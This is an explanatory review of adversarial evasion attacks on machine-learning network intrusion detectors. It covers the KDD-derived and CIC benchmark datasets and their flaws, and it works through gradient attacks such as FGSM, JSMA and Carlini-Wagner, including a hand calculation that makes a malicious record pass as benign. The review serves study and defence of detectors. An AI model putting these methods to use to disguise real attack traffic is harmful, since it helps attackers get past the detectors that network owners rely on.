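# Adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors trained on the KDD datasets and their successors

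## Intrusion detectors, traffic records and evasion attacks

A network intrusion detection system, or detector, is software that monitors network traffic and flags what looks like an attack. Many recent detectors contain a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to tell malicious traffic from benign. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes malicious traffic until the classifier labels it benign. Researchers have tested such attacks mostly on a few public datasets: KDD Cup 99 (from a 1999 data-mining contest), its cleaned version NSL-KDD, and the newer UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017.

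*Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007), a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes network-based systems from host-based ones. Network-based systems usually sit at the boundary of a network, near its firewalls and routers. Host-based systems monitor a single machine through its logs, running processes and files. A plain detector only raises alerts for an administrator to sort through, while an intrusion prevention system can also block the traffic.

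### Signatures and trained classifiers

The older way to detect attacks is to describe each one in advance. Suricata, a widely used open-source detector, uses such descriptions, called signatures or rules. According to *Rules Format*, a page of Suricata's documentation, a rule consists of an action (such as raising an alert or dropping the packet), a header that gives the protocol, addresses, ports and direction, and options that specify what to match. The page's sample rule raises an alert when a machine inside the network sends out a web request whose address contains the word "rule". An administrator can read a signature and know exactly why it matched, but signatures detect only what somebody has already described.

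To train a classifier, which needs no such description, developers collect many traffic records, label each one benign or malicious, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Such models are attractive because they can also catch variants of attacks for which no signature exists, as Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) explain in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*.

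The first generation of detectors read the payload, the content of each packet. Encryption hides the payload, and reading every packet takes a lot of computing power, so many later detectors work from summaries of whole connections, such as how long a connection lasted and how many bytes it carried.

### From packets to a vector of numbers

The KDD Cup 99 documentation hosted by the University of California, Irvine defines a connection as a sequence of TCP packets with a definite start and end, carrying data in both directions between a source address and a target address. TCP is the protocol beneath most web and email traffic. Software condenses each connection into a flow record, which is one row of a table whose columns are called features.

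In an invented example, a browser contacts a web server, sends 300 bytes, receives 4,500 bytes and closes the connection after two seconds. The network has just carried five connections to the same server within two seconds. The table gives six KDD-style features of this connection, with invented ranges for the training data.

| Feature | Meaning | Value | Range in the training data | Input to the classifier |
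|---|---|---|---|---|
| duration | length in seconds | 2 | 0 to 1,000 | 0.002 |
| protocol_type | protocol used | tcp | tcp, udp, icmp | 1, 0, 0 |
| service | service at the destination | http | http, smtp, telnet | 1, 0, 0 |
| src_bytes | bytes from source to destination | 300 | 0 to 10,000 | 0.03 |
| dst_bytes | bytes from destination to source | 4,500 | 0 to 50,000 | 0.09 |
| count | connections to the same host in the past two seconds | 5 | 0 to 500 | 0.01 |

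The last column reflects two routine conversions. One-hot encoding replaces a category with one column per possible value, and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Numbering the protocols 1, 2 and 3 would imply an order that does not exist. Min-max scaling subtracts a feature's smallest value in the training data and divides by the range, so that every feature runs from 0 to 1 and byte counts do not outweigh the other features. These conversions turn the six features into ten numbers. Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, apply the same two steps to the 41 features of NSL-KDD and get about 120.

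Some features also depend on other connections. The KDD designers computed "count" and related features over all connections to the same host or service in the past two seconds, because floods and scans produce bursts of connections. Some scans probe only once a minute, so the designers added features computed over the last 100 connections to the same host. Other attacks are contained in the payload of a single connection, so the records also include content features such as the number of failed logins.

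### How five common classifiers decide

Logistic regression multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability that the record is malicious. If the probability exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5, the detector raises an alert. The boundary between the two classes is therefore flat. It is a straight line if there are two features and a plane if there are three.

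A support vector machine also draws a boundary, but places it where the gap to the nearest training records on either side is widest. A kernel, a function that measures how similar two records are, allows the boundary to curve.

A decision tree classifies a record using a series of tests such as "is src_bytes above 0.02?". Each result leads either to another test or to a final classification. The training algorithm selects the tests that best separate malicious from benign records.

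A random forest combines many decision trees, often hundreds. Each tree is built from a random sample of the training records, and each split in it is chosen from a random selection of features. The forest classifies a record by combining the trees' votes, so the errors of individual trees partly cancel out.

A multilayer perceptron is a basic neural network that passes the vector through several layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to it. The final layer gives a probability, as in logistic regression, but the decision boundary can take almost any shape.

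Neural networks learn using gradients, which measure how much the error would change if each weight moved slightly. An attacker can compute gradients for the inputs instead of the weights to find which features to raise or lower. Logistic regression and support vector machines also have gradients, but decision trees do not, because a tree's output stays constant until a value crosses a threshold and then jumps. Apruzzese and colleagues note that gradient-based attacks work better against neural networks than against tree-based methods, though they regard every learning algorithm as vulnerable to some attack.

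### Evasion, access and transfer

NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training records, or tampers with the model itself, during training. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model without changing the model. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A perturbation budget limits how far it may differ from the original, measured by either the size of the change (written as epsilon, ε) or the number of features changed.

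Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's workings, but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. These outputs may be probabilities or only the final labels, which give the attacker less information. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls in between, such as knowing which features a detector uses but not its weights.

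An attacker without access to the target can train a substitute, called a surrogate model, make adversarial examples against it with white-box methods, and try them on the target. This depends on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported early on, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that a barely perceptible change that made one network misclassify an image could also fool a different network trained on a different part of the data.

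*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses white-box attacks on neural networks and a surrogate model to attack the random forest. It treats its white-box results as an upper bound on vulnerability, which holds only if the attack is strong. NIST describes several defences that only hid the gradients and that a later attack bypassed.

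Attacks also differ in what the attacker changes. A feature-space attack edits the numbers in the flow record. A packet-level attack changes the traffic itself, and software then computes the features from the new packets. Apruzzese and colleagues illustrate the difference with duration. In feature space, the researcher raises the duration of a malicious record. At packet level, the attacker has to make the malicious program communicate more slowly so that the connection lasts longer. This also changes other features, such as the byte rate, which falls because the same bytes are spread over more time. Outside the laboratory, an attacker could edit records directly only by taking over the part of the detector that computes them. Feature-space experiments are much easier to run, but a classifier's error on an edited record does not show that any real connection would produce that record.

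### Why "too small to see" does not work for traffic

The practice of limiting the size of a change comes from research on images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow and colleagues made a network misclassify a photograph by shifting its pixel values by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Such a small limit keeps the change invisible to people and ensures that the picture still shows the same thing.

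*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) proposes limiting attacks on tabular data by their cost to the attacker instead of by distance from the original record. Its example is a fraud detector that uses the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. It is unclear whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible, and a fraudster who escapes detection by raising the amount to $2,000 has still succeeded. A cost can apply to categories as well as numbers, and it can be higher in one direction than in the other. This suits network traffic, because a sender can usually add bytes to a connection, but removing them may remove part of the attack. Alhajjar and colleagues let features such as src_bytes only increase in their NSL-KDD experiments for much the same reason.

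The same budget can affect the features of the invented record above very differently. A change of 0.1 in the scaled values would add 100 seconds to a two-second connection and 1,000 bytes to the 300 that the browser sent. It could also change the protocol columns to 0.9, 0.1 and 0, which describes no protocol. *Categorical Robustness Assessment* calls budgets up to 0.1 modest. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), an evaluation on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, allows up to 0.2 in its realistic setting, which at most roughly doubles a typical feature. Whether either figure is modest for a given feature depends on the scaling and the kind of attack.

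Researchers disagree about whether adversarial changes need to be small. Alhajjar and colleagues see no need to look for the smallest change, because human observers do not easily recognise even large changes in traffic data. Apruzzese and colleagues want altered samples to differ only slightly from the originals, because otherwise an attacker could evade the detector without any adversarial technique, by writing new malware unlike anything in the training data. This is a reasonable way to define the research topic, but the owner of a network needs to detect both kinds of attack.

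Two other conditions matter more. First, the altered connection must be valid. Byte counts cannot be negative, packet counts must be whole numbers, and an average cannot exceed the corresponding maximum. Changing the protocol from TCP to UDP can break the transmission. Second, the attack can change only the features that the attacker controls. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, for example, leaves features of the server's replies unchanged.

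The connection must also still carry out the attack. *PLAA* (2026), a study of packet-level attacks, lists the requirements for this by attack type. A port scan must keep up a high rate, while an attack that works through a malicious request must preserve that request's content.

*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) provides an extreme example of what happens without the second condition. Its attack moves the changeable features of a malicious record step by step towards the average benign record. At the maximum setting, those features equal the benign average in every malicious record, whatever the original attack. The procedure corrects impossible values such as negative byte counts, but the paper acknowledges that a real attacker might still be unable to produce the traffic.

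### Measuring success

Suppose a detector classifies 10,000 records, of which 1,000 are malicious. The figures are invented.

| | Flagged as attack | Classified as benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious records | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Benign records | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

The detection rate is the share of malicious records that the detector flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The evasion rate is the share that it misses, here the remaining 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign records that the detector wrongly flags, here 90 of 9,000, or 1%. Even at this rate, a detector on a network with a million benign connections a day would raise 10,000 false alerts daily.

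Now an attacker alters the malicious records, and 400 of them pass as benign. The evasion rate rises from 10% to 40%, while the false-positive rate stays the same because the benign records are unchanged. Accuracy, the share of all records that the detector classifies correctly, falls only from 98.1% to 95.1%, so it is a poor measure of an evasion attack.

The evasion rate after an attack also needs to be compared with the rate before it. When Alhajjar and colleagues ran eleven classifiers on the unaltered malicious test records of NSL-KDD, the evasion rate already ranged from 27% for the multilayer perceptron to 47% for the decision tree. A rate of 45% after an attack would be a marked rise for the perceptron but slightly below the decision tree's original rate.

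## How the KDD datasets became the usual testbed

The high evasion rates that Alhajjar and colleagues measured on unaltered NSL-KDD records come partly from how the dataset was built. Its records come from traffic that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated in 1998 for DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. The organisers of a data-mining contest reused that traffic in 1999, and a Canadian team cleaned up the contest data in 2009 to produce NSL-KDD. Researchers have since adopted newer datasets but still use NSL-KDD.

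### From an Air Force simulation to contest data

DARPA wanted to evaluate research on intrusion detection, which requires traffic whose attacks are already known. According to the UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning*, the contest's task description, Lincoln Laboratory set up a network resembling a typical US Air Force one, operated it as if it were real and attacked it repeatedly. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues (2000), who ran the evaluation, report in *Evaluating intrusion detection systems* that the normal traffic resembled that of a government site with hundreds of users on thousands of hosts. The team launched more than 300 instances of 38 automated attacks on Unix machines amid this traffic. Scripts generated the benign traffic and people performed the complex tasks, according to *DARPA'98 Intrusion Detection Program*, an entry in the dataset catalogue of the German research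 institute Fraunhofer FKIE. The laboratory simulated the traffic to protect privacy, though critics later questioned how closely it resembled that of a real network.

Stolfo, Fan and colleagues (1999) turned the packets into connection records for the contest and published them as *KDD Cup 1999 Data*. Seven weeks of training traffic became about five million records, and two weeks of test traffic became about two million. Most researchers use a smaller test set of about 311,000 records.

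Of the 41 features in each record, nine describe the connection itself and 13 its content. Another nine cover the two-second window and ten the 100-connection window. The label is either "normal" or the name of one attack type. The attack types fall into four families:

- Denial of service (DoS) overloads a machine so that it cannot serve legitimate users.
- Probing scans a network for information that would help an attacker.
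- Remote to local (R2L) gives an outsider access to a machine as one of its users.
- User to root (U2R) gives an ordinary user full control of the machine.

According to the task description, the training data contains 24 attack types, and another 14 appear only in the test data. The total of 38 matches the number that Lippmann and colleagues report. More than a third of the attack types are therefore absent from the training data. Counts from the data files can differ from the official ones. For example, the 10% training sample in SCI2S's *KDD Cup 1999 data set* has 23 classes, made up of 22 attack types and normal traffic.

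### Duplicate records and easy scores

By 2009 researchers were reporting detection rates of 98% with 1% false alarms, yet few commercial products detected attacks by learning what normal traffic looks like. Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues looked for the reason in the data most of these researchers used, and *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (2009) identifies two problems with it.

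The first is duplication. The team removed every repeated record and counted what remained.

| | Original records | Distinct records | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, attacks | 3,925,650 | 262,178 | 93.3% |
| Training, normal | 972,781 | 812,814 | 16.4% |
| Training, total | 4,898,431 | 1,074,992 | 78.1% |
| Test, attacks | 250,436 | 29,378 | 88.3% |
| Test, normal | 60,591 | 47,911 | 20.9% |
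| Test, total | 311,027 | 77,289 | 75.2% |

Attacks make up 80% of the original training records but only 24% of the distinct ones. Much of the repetition comes from two flooding attacks, smurf and neptune, which open huge numbers of nearly identical connections. Tavallaee and colleagues cite earlier work that found that these two make up over 71% of the test records. Another team split the data into ten equal parts and found that four contained only smurf.

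Duplicates distort both training and testing. A learning algorithm that minimises total error mostly fits the records that occur most often, so it tends to learn little about the rare U2R and R2L attacks, which usually do more harm. In testing, a single decision about a duplicated record can count thousands of times in a classifier's score. A support vector machine in the study scored only 65% on the original test set, largely because it misclassified one very frequent record. Its score rose on a test set that included this record only once, while the other methods' scores fell.

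The second problem is that most records are too easy to classify. Tavallaee and colleagues drew three random samples of 50,000 training records each and trained seven kinds of classifier on each sample, including a random forest, a support vector machine and a multilayer perceptron. They then used all 21 models to classify every record in both the training and test sets. All 21 were right on 98% of the training records and 87% of the test records.

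Many papers at the time drew both their training and test records from the contest's training set, so even a simple method could reach about 98% accuracy. On the official test set, scores could vary only between about 87% and 100%. Tavallaee and colleagues concluded that accuracy, detection rate and false-positive rate on KDD Cup 99 were not suitable for judging a detector.

### How Tavallaee and colleagues built NSL-KDD

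To make a harder benchmark, the team grouped the distinct records by how many of the 21 models had classified them correctly, then kept a smaller fraction of the records in larger groups. The paper calls the selection inversely proportional to group size, but the fraction kept is one minus the group's share of all distinct records, so a group with *n* of the *N* distinct records contributes about *n*(1 − *n*/*N*) to the new dataset.

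| Models that were right | Distinct training records | Kept | Distinct test records | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 407 | 407 | 589 | 585 |
| 6–10 | 768 | 767 | 847 | 838 |
| 11–15 | 6,525 | 6,485 | 3,540 | 3,378 |
| 16–20 | 58,995 | 55,757 | 7,845 | 7,049 |
| All 21 | 1,008,297 | 62,557 | 64,468 | 10,694 |
| Total | 1,074,992 | 125,973 | 77,289 | 22,544 |

Almost every record that at least one of the 21 models got wrong was kept. Of the records that all 21 got right, only 6% in the training set and 17% in the test set were kept. The resulting files are KDDTrain+ and KDDTest+. A third file, KDDTest−21, leaves out all the test records that every model got right and has 11,850 records.

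The sampling left the attack families unbalanced. KDDTrain+ has 67,343 normal records, 45,927 denial-of-service records and 11,656 probing records, but only 995 R2L records and 52 U2R records. Results for U2R attacks are therefore based on very few examples.

Tavallaee and colleagues wrote that NSL-KDD kept some of the faults of the 1998 simulation and might not represent real networks perfectly. They argued that it could still help researchers compare methods because so few public datasets existed.

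### Why a multilayer perceptron scores about 77%

Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) trained multilayer perceptrons on NSL-KDD for *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, a study of attacks that obey the rules of network traffic. Their models averaged 77% accuracy on the official test set. They note that this agrees with earlier work, including the 77.41% that Tavallaee and colleagues got with a multilayer perceptron.

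The resampling explains part of this low figure. If the perceptron gets all 10,694 of the easiest test records right, it must get about 57% of the others right to reach 77.41% overall. Before the resampling, the easiest records made up 83% of the distinct test records, so the same perceptron would have scored about 93% on that set without being any better at detecting attacks.

The rest comes from the difference between the training and test data. The test set contains attack types that are absent from the training data, and the familiar types occur in different proportions. Debicha, Dricot and colleagues (2021) avoided both difficulties in *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems*. Instead of using KDDTest+, they split KDDTrain+ at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. Their neural network reached 99.61%, even though KDDTrain+ had gone through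 the same resampling. They also used a larger network and about four times as much training data, and trained it only to separate attacks from normal traffic, while Sheatsley and colleagues distinguished five classes. Still, the gap of more than 20 points is a good reason not to compare scores from the two kinds of split.

The choice of split also affects how many malicious records evade the detector before the attack. Sheatsley and colleagues generated adversarial examples from half of the official test set. That half contained 6,416 malicious records, and one of their models classified 2,532 of them (39%) as benign before any changes. The researchers attacked only the other 3,884. On a random split, such as the one Debicha and colleagues used, almost no malicious records evade the detector before the attack, so nearly all of its later errors come from the attack.

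### UNSW-NB15 and the CIC datasets

Researchers at the Australian Centre for Cyber Security released UNSW-NB15 in 2015 to address the shortcomings of the KDD data. They used IXIA PerfectStorm, a commercial traffic generator, to produce normal traffic and nine families of newer attacks, including exploits, worms, backdoors, reconnaissance and fuzzers (which send malformed input to a program to make it fail). They then computed the features with two network analysis tools, Argus and Bro.

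The full UNSW-NB15 dataset has about 2.5 million records, but most experiments use an official subset of 175,341 training and 82,332 test records. Pacheco and Sun (2021) attack classifiers trained on it in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and consider it more complex than KDD Cup 99 because its normal and malicious records are more alike. Its training and test records follow the same distribution, unlike those of the KDD sets. Models still have difficulty naming the attack family, and the perceptrons of Sheatsley and colleagues reached only 75% across the dataset's ten classes.

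CIC-IDS2017 comes from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity at the University of New Brunswick, the university where most of the NSL-KDD team worked. The institute recorded five days of traffic on a test network with several operating systems and common protocols for web, email and file transfer. *UNAD+* (2026), a study on detecting unknown attacks, counts 14 attacks in seven categories: brute force, Heartbleed (a flaw in encryption software), botnets, denial of service, distributed denial of service, web attacks and infiltration. The program CICFlowMeter computed the features from the recorded packets. The institute also published the packets, so researchers can change the traffic and recompute the features.

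CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is a larger successor that the institute produced with Canada's Communications Security Establishment, using a network built on Amazon's cloud service. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), which tests a combination of classifiers on both datasets, describes the 2018 traffic as heavier and harder to classify, with a more realistic mix of benign and malicious sessions.

| Dataset | Origin of the traffic | Records | Features | Classes | Official split |
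|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD Cup 99 | simulated Air Force network, 1998 | 4.9 million training, 311,027 test | 41 | normal and 4 attack families | yes |
| NSL-KDD (2009) | selection from KDD Cup 99 | 125,973 training, 22,544 test | 41 | normal and 4 attack families | yes |
| UNSW-NB15 (2015) | commercial traffic generator | 2.5 million; subset of 257,673 | 49 | normal and 9 attack families | yes, for the subset |
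| CIC-IDS2017 | test network, five days | about 2.8 million | about 80 | benign and 14 attacks | no |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | larger network on Amazon's cloud | about 16 million | about 80 | benign and attacks in the same 7 categories | no |

Papers give slightly different feature counts for the three newer datasets, because some include labels and identifiers such as addresses and others drop them.

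### Why attack researchers chose these data

Sheatsley and colleagues say they used NSL-KDD because they wanted to apply adversarial examples to a new field, other academics already knew the dataset well, and few sound alternatives existed.

Privacy is a major reason for the lack of data. Real traffic shows who communicates with whom, and often what they send. Pacheco and Sun point out that a public dataset would contain "important information about the network, the users, and the current system environment". Somebody also has to label every connection, and in real traffic nobody knows for certain which connections are malicious. In a simulation, labeling takes almost no extra work because the researchers launch the attacks themselves.

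NSL-KDD is also small. Tavallaee and colleagues kept it small enough for researchers to run experiments on the whole set instead of each picking a different random sample. This helps in attack research, where one experiment may involve training many models and altering thousands of records. Sheatsley and colleagues tested every change that one attack had produced on every record in the test set, which they could do only because the dataset has few features and few records. After one-hot encoding, an NSL-KDD record has about 120 inputs, compared with 2,700 for each of the small traffic-sign images in the same study.

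The datasets' format suits existing attack libraries, such as CleverHans and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which researchers had written for image classifiers. These libraries take an array of numbers, usually between 0 and 1, and a model whose gradients they can compute. After one-hot encoding and min-max scaling, a flow record meets the same input requirements as a small image. Sheatsley and colleagues and Pacheco and Sun used CleverHans, while Debicha and colleagues used the IBM library. Using existing libraries made the first experiments quick to run, although attacks made for images do not check that an altered record is valid.

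Researchers can compare their model's score with the many published ones to check that they are attacking a normally trained model, as Sheatsley and colleagues did with their score of 77%. The published scores are less consistent than they look, partly because researchers split the data in different ways. *Exploring discrepancies in findings obtained with the KDD Cup '99 data set*, by Engen, Vincent and Phalp, examines these inconsistencies.

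The datasets were also easy to get. The University of California, Irvine still offers KDD Cup 99 as a free download, which a few lines of Python can load. The University of New Brunswick allows anyone to copy and republish NSL-KDD as long as they cite it. The university now lists the dataset as unavailable, but Fraunhofer FKIE points to an unofficial copy on GitHub.

Pacheco and Sun did not accept these reasons and chose UNSW-NB15 and Bot-IoT, a dataset of attacks by networks of hijacked devices, because the traffic behind NSL-KDD dates from 1998. They also objected to redundant records in NSL-KDD's training set, but this criticism applies to KDD Cup 99, since Tavallaee and colleagues had removed the duplicates when they created NSL-KDD.

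### How often researchers use each dataset

Martins, Cruz and colleagues (2020) reviewed early attack studies in *Adversarial Machine Learning Applied to Intrusion and Malware Scenarios*. According to Pacheco and Sun's summary, six of the intrusion studies used NSL-KDD, three used CTU-13 (a dataset of botnet traffic) and one used CIC-IDS2017. Martins and colleagues concluded that the studies drew on a very small range of datasets and that the most used one was greatly outdated.

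The closest recent equivalent is *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 53 papers from 2018 to 2024. NSL-KDD is again the most used of the 61 datasets, which include some from finance and medicine. For comparison, two reviews cover more recent work on defence and detection. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025) covers defences that use generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce synthetic data, and its current version extends to June 2026. *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) covers detectors that learn from only a few examples of an attack.

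| Review | Subject | NSL-KDD | KDD Cup 99 | UNSW-NB15 | CIC-IDS2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martins and colleagues | attacks on intrusion detectors, to 2020 | 6 | – | – | 1 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | new attacks on tabular classifiers, 2018–2024 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues | defences with generative networks, 2021–2026 | 50 | 26 | 41 | 46 |
| *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* | detectors trained on few examples | 1 | – | 1 | 11 |

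Seven of the eight NSL-KDD papers in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues first appeared between 2018 and 2021. Only one appeared from 2022 on, compared with four that use CTU-13. These numbers are small, and the review probably misses many relevant studies. It includes only papers that propose a new attack, which excludes those that run known attacks on a familiar dataset. Its main search also required the phrase "tabular data", which network security researchers may not use.

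In intrusion detection more broadly, CIC-IDS2017 is now about as common as NSL-KDD. *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) lists these two and UNSW-NB15 as the most common datasets in the literature it covers. *A Tri-Axis Systematic Literature Review of AI-Powered Cyber Defense* (Chizari et al., 2026) also finds these three dominant. Studies of few-shot detection now almost never use NSL-KDD.

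Elsewhere, NSL-KDD often remains a second or third benchmark. *GMA-SAWGAN-GP* (2026), which generates synthetic records to train detectors, uses all three datasets. *UNAD+* uses CIC-IDS2017 for its more recent attacks and adds NSL-KDD because it is widely used and has a different structure. Dyrmishi and colleagues see some inertia in the continued use of old datasets. New studies need earlier results for comparison, and NSL-KDD has more of them than most alternatives.

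## Experiments on neural networks with full access to the model

Many early experiments on NSL-KDD ran attacks designed for images against a neural network whose weights the researchers knew. The same attacks are still in use. *Residual-guided hybrid framework for adversarially robust deep learning-based network intrusion detection* (2026) tests its defence against four of the five described below.

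A network's loss, J(θ, x, y), measures how far its output for a record x is from the correct label y when the network has weights θ. The attacks keep θ fixed and use the gradient ∇ₓJ to adjust x. For each feature, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as that feature increases.

The attacks use different measures of how much a record has changed. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered records. The L0 norm is the number of features changed.

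### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for images, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

FGSM uses only the sign of each number in the gradient, so every feature with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε. The attacker fixes ε in advance rather than minimising the change, and the step raises the loss as much as possible within that limit if the network is roughly linear near the record.

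In the targeted version, the attacker replaces y with the desired label, such as "benign", and subtracts the step instead of adding it. This matters for detectors that name the attack family, because an untargeted attack might only make a denial-of-service record look like a probe, which would still raise an alert.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller step size α:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)))

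The projection Π pulls the record back whenever a feature has moved more than ε from its original value. The basic iterative method (BIM) is nearly the same as PGD, but it starts from the original record, while PGD starts from a random point within the limit and can restart from others. Debicha (2023) writes in a doctoral thesis, *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks*, that their results are usually so similar that researchers often run only one.

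### JSMA, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) tries to change as few features as possible. It begins with the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ, each of which gives the effect of feature i on the network's output for class j. For a target class t, the attack gives each feature a saliency score:

S(i) = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|, with the sum over all classes except t

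JSMA gives a feature a score of zero unless raising it would raise the target class's output and lower the combined output of the other classes. The reverse rule finds features to lower. The attack changes the feature with the highest score, recalculates the table and repeats until the record reaches the target class or the number of changed features reaches a cap. In the original image experiments, which Pacheco and Sun summarise, JSMA succeeded 97% of the time and changed about 4% of the inputs. Sheatsley and colleagues later adapted it to obey the rules of network traffic.

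DeepFool looks for the shortest straight-line path to the decision boundary. If f(x) is a score that equals zero on the boundary, and the boundary is flat, the shortest change that reaches it is

r = −f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

where ‖∇f(x)‖ is the L2 length of the gradient. A neural network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool treats it as flat near the current record, moves there, and repeats the calculation until the label changes.

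The Carlini-Wagner attack treats the problem as one of numerical optimisation. In its most common version, the attacker looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The function g is zero or negative only when the altered record has reached the desired class. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and reaching that class, and the attacker finds it by search. Other versions of the attack minimise the L0 or L∞ norm. The attack takes much more computing time than FGSM, but it defeated defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first.

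| Attack | What it limits or minimises | Features changed |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | limits each change to ε (L∞) | nearly all, by ε each |
| PGD | limits each change to ε (L∞) | nearly all, by up to ε each |
| JSMA | keeps the number of changed features low (L0) | few, often by large amounts |
| DeepFool | minimises straight-line distance (L2), approximately | nearly all, by different amounts |
| Carlini-Wagner | minimises L2, or L0 or L∞ in other versions | most, in the L2 version |

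In 2017, Rigaki and Elragal measured how many features FGSM and JSMA alter on NSL-KDD. According to Pacheco and Sun, FGSM altered 100% of the features and JSMA about 6%.

### FGSM on a one-layer network

Logistic regression is a neural network with a single layer, so it is simple enough to attack by hand. Suppose a detector uses three scaled features, with weights of 2.0, −1.5 and 0.5 and a constant, or bias, of −0.2. A malicious record has the values (0.6, 0.2, 0.4). Its attack score is

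2.0 × 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.9

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a score s, turns this into a probability of 0.71, and the detector raises an alert.

For a malicious record with probability p, the gradient of the loss is (p − 1) times the weights. Here that is −0.29 × (2.0, −1.5, 0.5), or about (−0.58, 0.43, −0.14). FGSM uses only the signs, so it lowers the first and third features and raises the second. With ε = 0.3, the record becomes (0.3, 0.5, 0.1) and its score is

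2.0 × 0.3 − 1.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3

The probability is now 0.43, and the record passes as benign.

The score fell by 1.2, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values (0.3 × 4.0). Each extra feature adds to this sum, even if its weight is small. With 120 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.5, an ε of only 0.05 would lower the score by 3, enough to reduce a probability of 0.95 to just below 0.5.

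But if the attacker can change only the first feature, the same ε of 0.3 lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3. The probability is then 0.57, so the detector still flags the record. The attacker would have to lower that feature by 0.45 to reach the boundary.

The smallest change is different under each of the three norms. The change in each row of the table brings the score exactly to zero, so a slightly larger one would evade the detector.

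| Norm minimised | Changes to the three features | Features changed | Largest change | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (FGSM with the smallest sufficient ε) | −0.225, +0.225, −0.225 | 3 | 0.225 | 0.39 |
| L2 (DeepFool) | −0.277, +0.208, −0.069 | 3 | 0.277 | 0.35 |
| L0 (one feature, as in JSMA) | −0.45, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

PGD has no advantage over FGSM here because the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere. In a network with several layers, the signs can change as the attack alters the input, so recalculating them at each step usually makes the attack stronger.

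### Two studies from 2018

*Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection With Adversaries* (Wang, 2018) tested FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks against a multilayer perceptron trained on NSL-KDD. The main measure was the AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate at every threshold. For a two-class detector, the AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious record gets a higher attack score than a randomly chosen benign one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

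*Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, Alatwi and Morisset's (2021) review of 61 studies, reports that the network's AUC fell from 0.94 on unaltered records to 0.80 under Carlini-Wagner, 0.50 under JSMA and 0.44 under FGSM. The attacks could also reduce the accuracy of denial-of-service detection from 93% to 24%. Pacheco and Sun state that the targeted version of FGSM was the most effective attack.

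Wang also found that seven features accounted for most of the changes across the attacks, and discussed how an attacker might alter each by hand. Alatwi and Morisset conclude that these features need better protection. But an attacker may not be able to control a feature that a network relies on heavily, so how often the attacks change a feature is not enough to show how exposed a detector is. Wang considered JSMA the most realistic of the four attacks because it changes fewer features, and an adversary is unlikely to be able to alter many at once.

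In a simpler experiment, Warzyński and Kołaczek (2018, *Intrusion detection systems vulnerability on adversarial examples*) trained a feed-forward network to separate NSL-KDD attacks from normal traffic, then altered the records with FGSM. The network classified every altered attack record as normal. Alatwi and Morisset give the false-negative rate as zero, but also say that every adversarial record passed as benign. If malicious records are the positive class, the rate should be 100%, so the zero is probably a slip.

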